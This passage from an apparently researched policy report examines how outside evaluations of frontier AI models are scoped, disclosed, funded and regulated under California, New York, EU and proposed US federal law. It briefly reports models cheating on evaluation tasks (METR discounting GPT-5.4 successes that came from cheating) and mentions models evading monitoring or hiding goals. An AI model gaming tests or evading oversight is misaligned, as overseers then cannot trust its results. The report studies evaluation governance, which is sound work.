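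Without a specific refusal, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI has broken its agreement with Apollo. It is easier to judge Altman's September pledge, which OpenAI had not kept by early December. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and the published terms for Apollo and METR are also clearly narrower than an employee's access. The access OpenAI gave outsiders was still valuable, and it could fulfill the pledge in a later phase. Apollo has said that its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, which should show how much the missing access mattered.

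## Standards for stating the scope and limits of an outside evaluation

Apollo chose to list the questions it can't assess at OpenAI, but a less careful evaluator could leave that list out. Since August 2025, evaluators, companies and government institutes have published several voluntary standards for reporting an outside evaluation. These standards mostly agree on how to describe a test, but much less on whether to describe the arrangement behind it, such as who paid and who could block publication. Most misunderstandings so far, though, have been about the arrangement.

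### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations. Its 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, among others, for the forum's launch in San Diego.

Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as covering who the evaluator was, what it examined, and what limited its access and its freedom to publish. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and its pay can't depend on the results. It must be free to choose its methods. Charnock and colleagues quote a further requirement that the evaluator have enough technical access to assess the characteristics it is testing.

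SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, tells readers which versions it got, and states in its public report if its access was insufficient. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, and it discloses in every report whether it took funding. When it redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

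The word "sufficient" matters a lot because the evaluator has to judge for itself what qualifies. Disclosing that SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model tells readers the test was limited, but doesn't make it more thorough.

AEF-1 can also conflict with a developer's contract. For example, one of OpenAI's published clauses makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator that has adopted AEF-1 could refuse such a clause, but the developer could then hire an evaluator that hasn't.

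### What companies and governments want reported

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes in its August report on third-party assessments how member companies use outsiders "where appropriate" to support their own risk assessments, first in measuring what a model can do and then in judging the protections around it. The guidance is useful to a company that wants a second opinion, but it starts from the company's process rather than what the public needs to know.

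OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every report state which claim the evaluator is testing: that a model can do something when evaluators try hard to get it to, that its safeguards withstand an attack, or that it outperforms another model under equal conditions. Evaluators should also describe the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), the budget, and their checks for cheating, refusals and broken questions.

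Two examples from OpenAI show why an outside evaluation should state its scope and limits. When UK AISI raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The score from the smaller budget was therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

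Someone who follows the playbook's advice will misread fewer scores. But the playbook opens by praising "independent, trusted" evaluations and does not mention payment, conflicts of interest or the right to publish. Four weeks later, METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol report, which OpenAI had the right to approve. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in the playbook without telling readers that the developer had that right.

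The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the minimum that evaluators should report, including the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact system evaluated, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and give a confidence interval for nearly all results. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its score is 74% to 89%, so a competitor that scores 87 may be no better.

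The institute recommends that evaluators withhold jailbreak methods, hazardous test questions and part of each test set, since developers might train on anything public. But it suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a secret test set, so that readers can still judge the results.

Canada belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from ten governments, counting the European Union as one. In its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to acknowledge what they have left out. The guidance covers only computer-graded tests. It excludes red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover the 2023 tests of GPT-4 or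 METR's time horizons. UK AISI's account of the network's discussions lists what evaluators should share, and how flexible a standard report template should be, as open questions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even with a complete description of an evaluation, readers still have to judge how much to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help them do so.

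| Level | Duration | Main access | What a reader may believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, including their reasoning; filters can be switched off; some internal documents and interviews | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system, if the company's statements are true | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practice that differs from policy; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
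| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; full safety arguments; computing records; past incidents; interviews across several teams | The company did what it claims in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most corner-cutting would come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion |
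| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Even a company working hard to cheat would be caught before it did serious harm | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

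"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice and lists METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and projects that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026. It rates AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for now.

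METR's work at Anthropic later in 2026 moved towards AAL-2, because it drew on internal data and staff interviews. But an AAL-2 auditor would also verify that the models it examined were the ones in use, and would rely mainly on evidence it had gathered itself, whereas METR still relied heavily on figures Anthropic supplied.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can be misleading about everything else. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens. An auditor may check the flagship model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat is built into an agent. Good security around the public product does little if someone can steal the model's weights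 from the company's internal systems. METR came to a similar view after its four-company pilot.

One drawback of the levels is that even the lowest is called an audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as one under some other industries' standards. A developer could announce that it had passed "a frontier AI audit" after three weeks in which the auditor took most of the developer's statements on trust. METR said in 2024 that it had not audited anyone, but several of its staff have since co-authored a paper that applies the word to METR's work. The label is harmless if the level is always stated with it, but a press release could easily omit the level.

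The three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month could also cause confusion. AL1 means black-box access and minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. AL2 means grey-box access and substantial information, for releases with much greater abilities. AL3 means white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step-change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results. These levels describe what an evaluator received, not how much a reader should believe the findings, since an evaluator with AL3 access for two days might still learn very little.

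### One list of fields, filled in for GPT-5.6 Sol

Together, these standards and METR's 2024 correction suggest ten things that a report on an outside evaluation should state. The table applies them to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more candid than most.

| Field | Where it comes from | What METR's report states |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | SecureBio, OpenAI, Canadian AI Safety Institute | The final model and a "railfree" version |
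| Time | SecureBio | **Gap:** not stated |
| Access | AEF-1 | Remote access, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a risk questionnaire |
| Scope, and who set it | AEF-1, for the scope | Mainly abilities, not alignment, with METR's reason. **Gap:** who set the scope |
| Publication terms | AEF-1 | A non-disclosure agreement and an approval right, with METR's understanding of how OpenAI would use it |
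| Redactions | SecureBio | No changes that METR considered problematic. **Gap:** whether anything was removed, and of what kind |
| Payment | AEF-1 | **Gap:** not stated |
| Conflicts of interest | AEF-1, Canadian AI Safety Institute | **Gap:** not stated |
| Effect on release | METR's 2024 correction | **Gap:** not stated |
| What was not tested | Brundage and colleagues | Whether the model had learned to evade monitoring, which METR thought such tests couldn't establish. **Gap:** other dangers left out, such as biological weapons |

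METR has answered the questions about payment and conflicts of interest elsewhere, but someone who reads only the GPT-5.6 Sol report won't see the answers. METR could have filled most of the gaps with a sentence each, probably without revealing anything confidential.

The missing information about release matters most for readers who might mistake the evaluation for oversight. METR reported on 26 June, the day OpenAI began offering the model to selected customers, and readers can't tell whether a worse result would have changed OpenAI's plans. If the developer made no commitment to act on the results, saying so in print would be useful, though awkward.

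An expiry condition would be a sensible addition to the list. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the model version and safeguards it depends on, and to lapse when these change. That would make it harder for a company to quote a spring evaluation in the autumn, after replacing the model's filters.

### Whether disclosure is enough

The case for these standards assumes that people who learn about a conflict of interest will adjust for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could look more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of the volunteers they advised knew this.

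Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid for accuracy, about $20 when they had a reason to aim high that the guesser didn't know about, and about $24 when the guesser did know. Guessers went about $6 below the advice on average after disclosure, compared with about $3 without it. But the extra $3 didn't make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate and they earned less money.

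In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found that advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount what they said and because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Other experiments have been less discouraging. Ismayilov and Potters reported their result in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it.

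Unlike a stranger guessing at coins, an AI evaluator publishes under its own name, will want people to believe its next report, and isn't paid according to how many readers it misleads. So there is little reason to think that METR's independence notes have made METR less honest. The guessers' difficulty applies more closely to readers of these notes. Someone who learns that OpenAI could have blocked parts of a report knows to trust it somewhat less, but has no good way to work out how much less.

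The 2011 paper also reports that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. For AI, this suggests publishing a developer's summary beside the evaluator's own account, or having a second organisation working under different terms examine the same evidence.

Sah and Loewenstein's result gives another reason to keep disclosing. Evaluators who have to publish their contract terms may bargain for ones they aren't embarrassed to publish. Apollo's November 2026 agreement, under which OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, is at least consistent with this.

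A disclosure helps only if readers see it. METR rightly put its note about OpenAI's approval at the top of the GPT-5.6 Sol report. But in the first sentence of the summary, METR describes the work as "an independent external evaluation", and it warns readers only in a footnote not to treat the work as formal oversight. Journalists will probably quote the summary, so METR should have put the warning there too.

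### Changing who pays, who chooses and who corrects

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. One proposal for removing it is to separate the evaluator's income from the company it evaluates. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together its founding members to provide the first instalment. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withdrawing its fee.

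The cost looks manageable. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, twenty AAL-1 audits a year would cost $6 million to $12 million, far less than donors recently promised to METR alone. A bigger difficulty is that the Frontier Model Forum represents the companies under evaluation. If it also controlled the fund, evaluators would depend on the whole industry's goodwill and might avoid findings that embarrassed all the Forum's members. A board without an industry majority would reduce this problem.

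Pooled funding also does not reduce evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access. METR takes no money from these companies, but its need for their cooperation still affected how it ran the four-company pilot.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would address a different weakness. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want standard contract terms to discourage companies from shopping around for auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

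The best evidence for this remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hire and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

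The researchers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The changes would also be harder to copy for frontier AI, because there are few evaluators, their skills differ, and an assessment of a model's hidden goals is harder to repeat than a smoke reading. Still, an outside body could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, or appoint a second evaluator to check a sample of the first's work.

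Developers could also give evaluators the right to correct how developers describe their work. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer publish a summary of its audit with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

A contract could go a little further and let the evaluator correct, without asking permission, any public claim about what it tested, for how long and on what terms. This would expose almost no confidential information. It would have let ARC Evals explain in March 2023 that it had no right to raise the alarm about GPT-4, and let ORCAA object when HireVue claimed that a single use of its software was representative.

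A right to dispute a developer's account of an evaluation would work only if evaluators used it, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason not to. It would be more reliable to require the developer to get the evaluator's confirmation that the account is fair before publishing it, because the evaluator wouldn't have to start a dispute. Neither measure would stop a newspaper or a minister from overstating what a test had shown. But either would cost a developer far less than an audit, and a developer that already describes its evaluations accurately would have little to lose by agreeing.

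## Laws on disclosing outside evaluations and on false safety claims

California, New York and the European Union have adopted binding rules on outside evaluation of the most capable AI models. Companies that mislead people can also be liable under consumer law, securities law and new bans in the two states' AI laws. Both the evaluation rules and the laws against misleading claims are hard to apply to a statement that is true but leaves out the terms of the evaluation.

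### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

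The statute doesn't define "extent". A developer could reasonably read it as covering the number of days evaluators had, their level of access and their right to publish, or only their names. A developer that used no evaluators can comply by saying so. Even that is an improvement on 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

The company must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the company promises an outside evaluation of every model and then skips one, the state can fine it. A company that promises only to consider outside evaluation does not run that risk, so its lawyers may prefer the vaguer promise.

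When a developer redacts one of these documents, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This rule applies to the developer's own documents but not to a report that an evaluator writes and the developer edits.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public has no right to see them, even though the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI was using internally.

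New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's clause on evaluators, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is the same as California's. But New York also created an office to administer the act, and Wiley notes that the office can add reporting and publication requirements. The office could therefore require developers to state how much time an evaluator had and who could block its report, without a new law.

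### What lawmakers took out

Both states considered compulsory audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give what the Assembly privacy committee's earlier analysis called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Lawmakers dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of internal use confidential to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

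An earlier bill, printed by the New York State Senate, would have required an annual independent audit from the day the law took effect. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report with "appropriate redactions". Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act has no audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

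Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without third-party verification, California risks enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the state's own expert report on frontier AI, which concluded that "Transparency alone is insufficient". That seems right, because an attorney general who has only the developer's summary can't easily tell whether it is accurate. But the audits would have been weak too, because they would have compared each developer with a protocol the developer had written, much as PwC compared Facebook with a list of controls that Facebook's managers had chosen.

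Lawmakers also removed whistleblower protections that would have mattered to evaluators. Under SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop employees who work on the most serious risks from warning the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Lawmakers struck contractors from this protection, according to the committee's analysis. New York's earlier bill had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed such risks for the developer, but the final act has no whistleblower protections.

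SB 53 protects an OpenAI employee who works with METR and reports a danger to California. It doesn't give equivalent protection to a METR employee who learns of the same danger under a confidentiality agreement, though other whistleblower laws might help. Extending the protection to evaluators would reveal no trade secrets to competitors. It would also make an evaluator's silence somewhat more reassuring, because the public would know that a contract couldn't stop the evaluator from warning the state.

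### The European code

The European Union goes further and expects outside evaluation by default. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

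A developer that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, with two exceptions. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The second is when the developer searches early for evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

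The second exception closely resembles a proposal from the think tank interface for outside assessment unless a four-week search for an assessor failed. The first exception is easier to abuse because the developer itself judges whether the models are similar, partly from "light-weight" benchmarks. It should rarely apply to a flagship model, though, because it requires that the new model's scores not be meaningfully higher than the old one's.

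Evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The code is more specific about time, with a guideline of 20 business days.

By the time it releases a model, the developer must normally give the EU's AI Office a report that includes:

- what access and other resources the evaluators had
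- why it chose those evaluators, or why it used none
- whether and how their input affected the decision to go ahead
- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows

This covers a gap in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't mention how the results would affect the release. The AI Office also gets the developer's report without redactions, except those required by national security law. A developer can have the evaluators send details of their access directly to the AI Office.

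The public gets much less information than European officials do. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to mention evaluators. An official may therefore know that an outside evaluator had three days to test a model, while European customers know only that an evaluator was involved.

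The code limits developers' control over the publication of findings about their models, but mainly after release. Developers must give some independent researchers free access to models on the market, and normally can't delay or block publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days. The code sets no such limit for evaluators who test a model before release, although their findings are the most likely to affect it.

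| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Outside evaluation compulsory | No | No | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
| What the public learns about it | The "extent" of evaluators' involvement | The same | Possibly nothing |
| What only the regulator learns | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Evaluators' access, reasons for choosing them, effect on the release |
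| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act itself sets the fines in the last column. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when answering a formal request, but this rule doesn't apply to what the developer tells the public.

### When a statement counts as misleading

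SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face fines. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances", an exception lawmakers added late. New York's final act has the same ban and exception.

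A developer has to meet both parts of the exception, so sincerity alone isn't enough. Some exception is sensible, because the science is uncertain and a company that honestly reports a low risk may turn out to be wrong. It is less clear why a company needs the exception when it describes its own contract with an evaluator, since it knows what the contract allows.

New York's earlier bill expressly covered misleading "omissions" as well as statements. That would have suited this problem better, but the bill applied only to developers who misled people knowingly, and knowledge is often harder to prove than unreasonableness.

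The main federal law on deceptive claims is the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. A true statement can be deceptive if it omits information people need to avoid misunderstanding it.

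One example in the FTC's guides on endorsements resembles an AI evaluation. A drug company pays an outside organisation to study its product, and the organisation designs and runs the study. If the company then advertises the findings, it should disclose that it paid, because consumers might otherwise give the results too much weight. The same reasoning arguably supports disclosing that a developer can block an evaluator's report, since knowing this seems at least as likely to change how people see the result as knowing about payment.

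The FTC's AI cases so far have concerned simpler claims. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it used images of about 100,000 people. The company agreed not to make claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

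A week earlier, the FTC had settled with Evolv, whose AI scanners look for weapons at schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The BBC also reported in 2024 that Evolv had credited a British government agency with tests that a private company had carried out using the agency's specifications. The testing company objected to the claim that it had "validated" the system. The FTC's case was about the scanners' performance, which was easier to check than how customers understood a word like "validated".

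### Share sales

Securities law may be a stronger check, because both investors and the government can sue. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement. If that document contains a material falsehood, or omits a fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading, buyers can generally recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They have to prove intent or recklessness for statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

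In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue for pure silence under the main securities anti-fraud rule, but can sue over half-truths. It compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert. An AI developer's statement that "our model was independently evaluated" resembles the half-truth about dessert.

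In *Omnicare* (2015), the Court considered statements of opinion in registration statements. If a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors may reasonably assume that it first made some serious inquiry, and the statement may mislead them if it did not. Similarly, a company that tells investors it believes its models are safe, and cites an outside evaluation, may imply that the evaluation was thorough enough to support that belief.

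Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares, is now subject to these rules. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report contained both agreement and criticism. If a company cited such a review to investors and mentioned only the agreement, investors could argue that the company had told them a half-truth. The company could answer that the review was public, so investors already had the missing information. That defence would be much weaker if the company had blocked the review.

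### One sentence under each law

Suppose the invented developer Larkfield releases another model. This time Tern has three days to test it for help with biological weapons, and Larkfield can block Tern's report. Larkfield writes, "Our model was independently evaluated before release."

| Law | What would make the sentence a violation | Larkfield's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, duty to disclose | The transparency report contains nothing else about Tern, and a court decides that this doesn't summarise the "extent" of its involvement | The statute mentions neither days nor contract terms |
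| SB 53, ban on misleading statements | The missing facts are material, and Larkfield acted in bad faith or unreasonably | Every word is true, and other developers write the same |
| RAISE Act | The same from January 2027, or Larkfield breaks a more detailed rule that the new office has adopted | The same, until there is such a rule |
| EU code and AI Act | Larkfield fails to tell the AI Office about Tern's access, or can't justify the three days | The code doesn't govern how it describes the test to customers |
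| FTC Act | Reasonable customers think Tern had more time or freedom, and this affects what they buy | Customers know that evaluations vary |
| Securities law | The sentence is in a share offering, and the missing facts would matter to investors | The filing warns elsewhere that outside tests are limited |

Larkfield would probably escape penalties under most of these laws, because "independently evaluated" has no agreed meaning and a prosecutor would first have to establish what readers took it to mean. Investors know roughly what "audited accounts" are, so a company that used that phrase for three days' work under a veto would clearly be in trouble. The FTC could commission a survey to find out what customers think an independent evaluation involves, but the experiments with AI labels have produced mixed results, so a survey might not help.

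The missing facts are also hard to discover. The contract that contains them may be confidential, and the people at Tern who know about them may not be free to talk. The attorney general can demand documents, but first needs some reason to suspect Larkfield. Even then, the good-faith exception could protect a company that had followed common practice. The case would be very different if an internal message showed that someone at Larkfield had suggested leaving out the three days because they sounded bad.

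Requiring developers to disclose specific facts would be much easier. If they had to state how many days an evaluator had, which version it tested, who paid and who could block its report, the attorney general wouldn't need to prove what anyone believed. Larkfield's report would be missing four required items. Legislators could take the list from the voluntary standards, and New York's office could probably start requiring these facts without waiting for legislators.

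Such a rule would discourage some short, informal tests, which can still find dangerous faults, and developers may object to it for that reason. The effect would probably be small, because the rule would not prohibit any test and a developer could disclose a three-day trial in one sentence.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

These laws have led to little public enforcement over claims about outside evaluators. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this and considered the framework's wording ambiguous. Because the argument was over what OpenAI had promised, a vaguer framework would have protected the company better.

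California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November is the most serious action so far. The allegation of 80 incidents concerns how OpenAI managed its models, not how it described its evaluators. The September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office was an inquiry, not a legal complaint. New York can't bring a case under its act until 2027.

This does not show that developers have complied, because SB 53 is less than a year old, investigations are often secret, and a misleading sentence about an evaluation rarely has an identifiable victim who would complain.

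### The federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to make the disclosures that California and New York require.

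Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. That would keep the law flexible, but an evaluator needs some standard to reach a verdict the public can interpret. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, giving the government the power that many people wrongly thought ARC Evals had in 2023. It would also make officials responsible for a decision they might get wrong or make for political reasons. The confusion over GPT-5.6's "green light" suggests they would need to explain their decisions publicly.

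The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They wouldn't need a company's invitation, whereas METR does, and that is the main weakness of its position. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and the government would have to hire people whom AI companies also want. Europe has had the same hiring problem. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety rules endorsed a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and urged the Commission to change how it recruits.

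The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers couldn't release an advanced system without taking part. Blumenthal presents the bill as requiring independent audits, but it provides for classified testing, so the government could learn a great deal that the public would not.

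Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. Under the draft, private evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without licensing, new evaluators could start work more easily, which could relieve the shortage, but developers could also look for the least demanding evaluator. Requiring a court's agreement would guard against arbitrary decisions, though evidence of an imminent catastrophe might come too late.

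The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A federal law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without an equivalent clause could end the duty to disclose evaluators' involvement, even while it increased the number of evaluations.

Government evaluators would be less dependent on developers, but they wouldn't necessarily tell the public more. CAISI, for instance, hasn't listed the evaluations it has completed. A federal law could require the regulator to publish, for each model, who tested it, for how long, what the testers couldn't examine and whether the results changed the release. Most of that could be public even when the findings had to stay secret.
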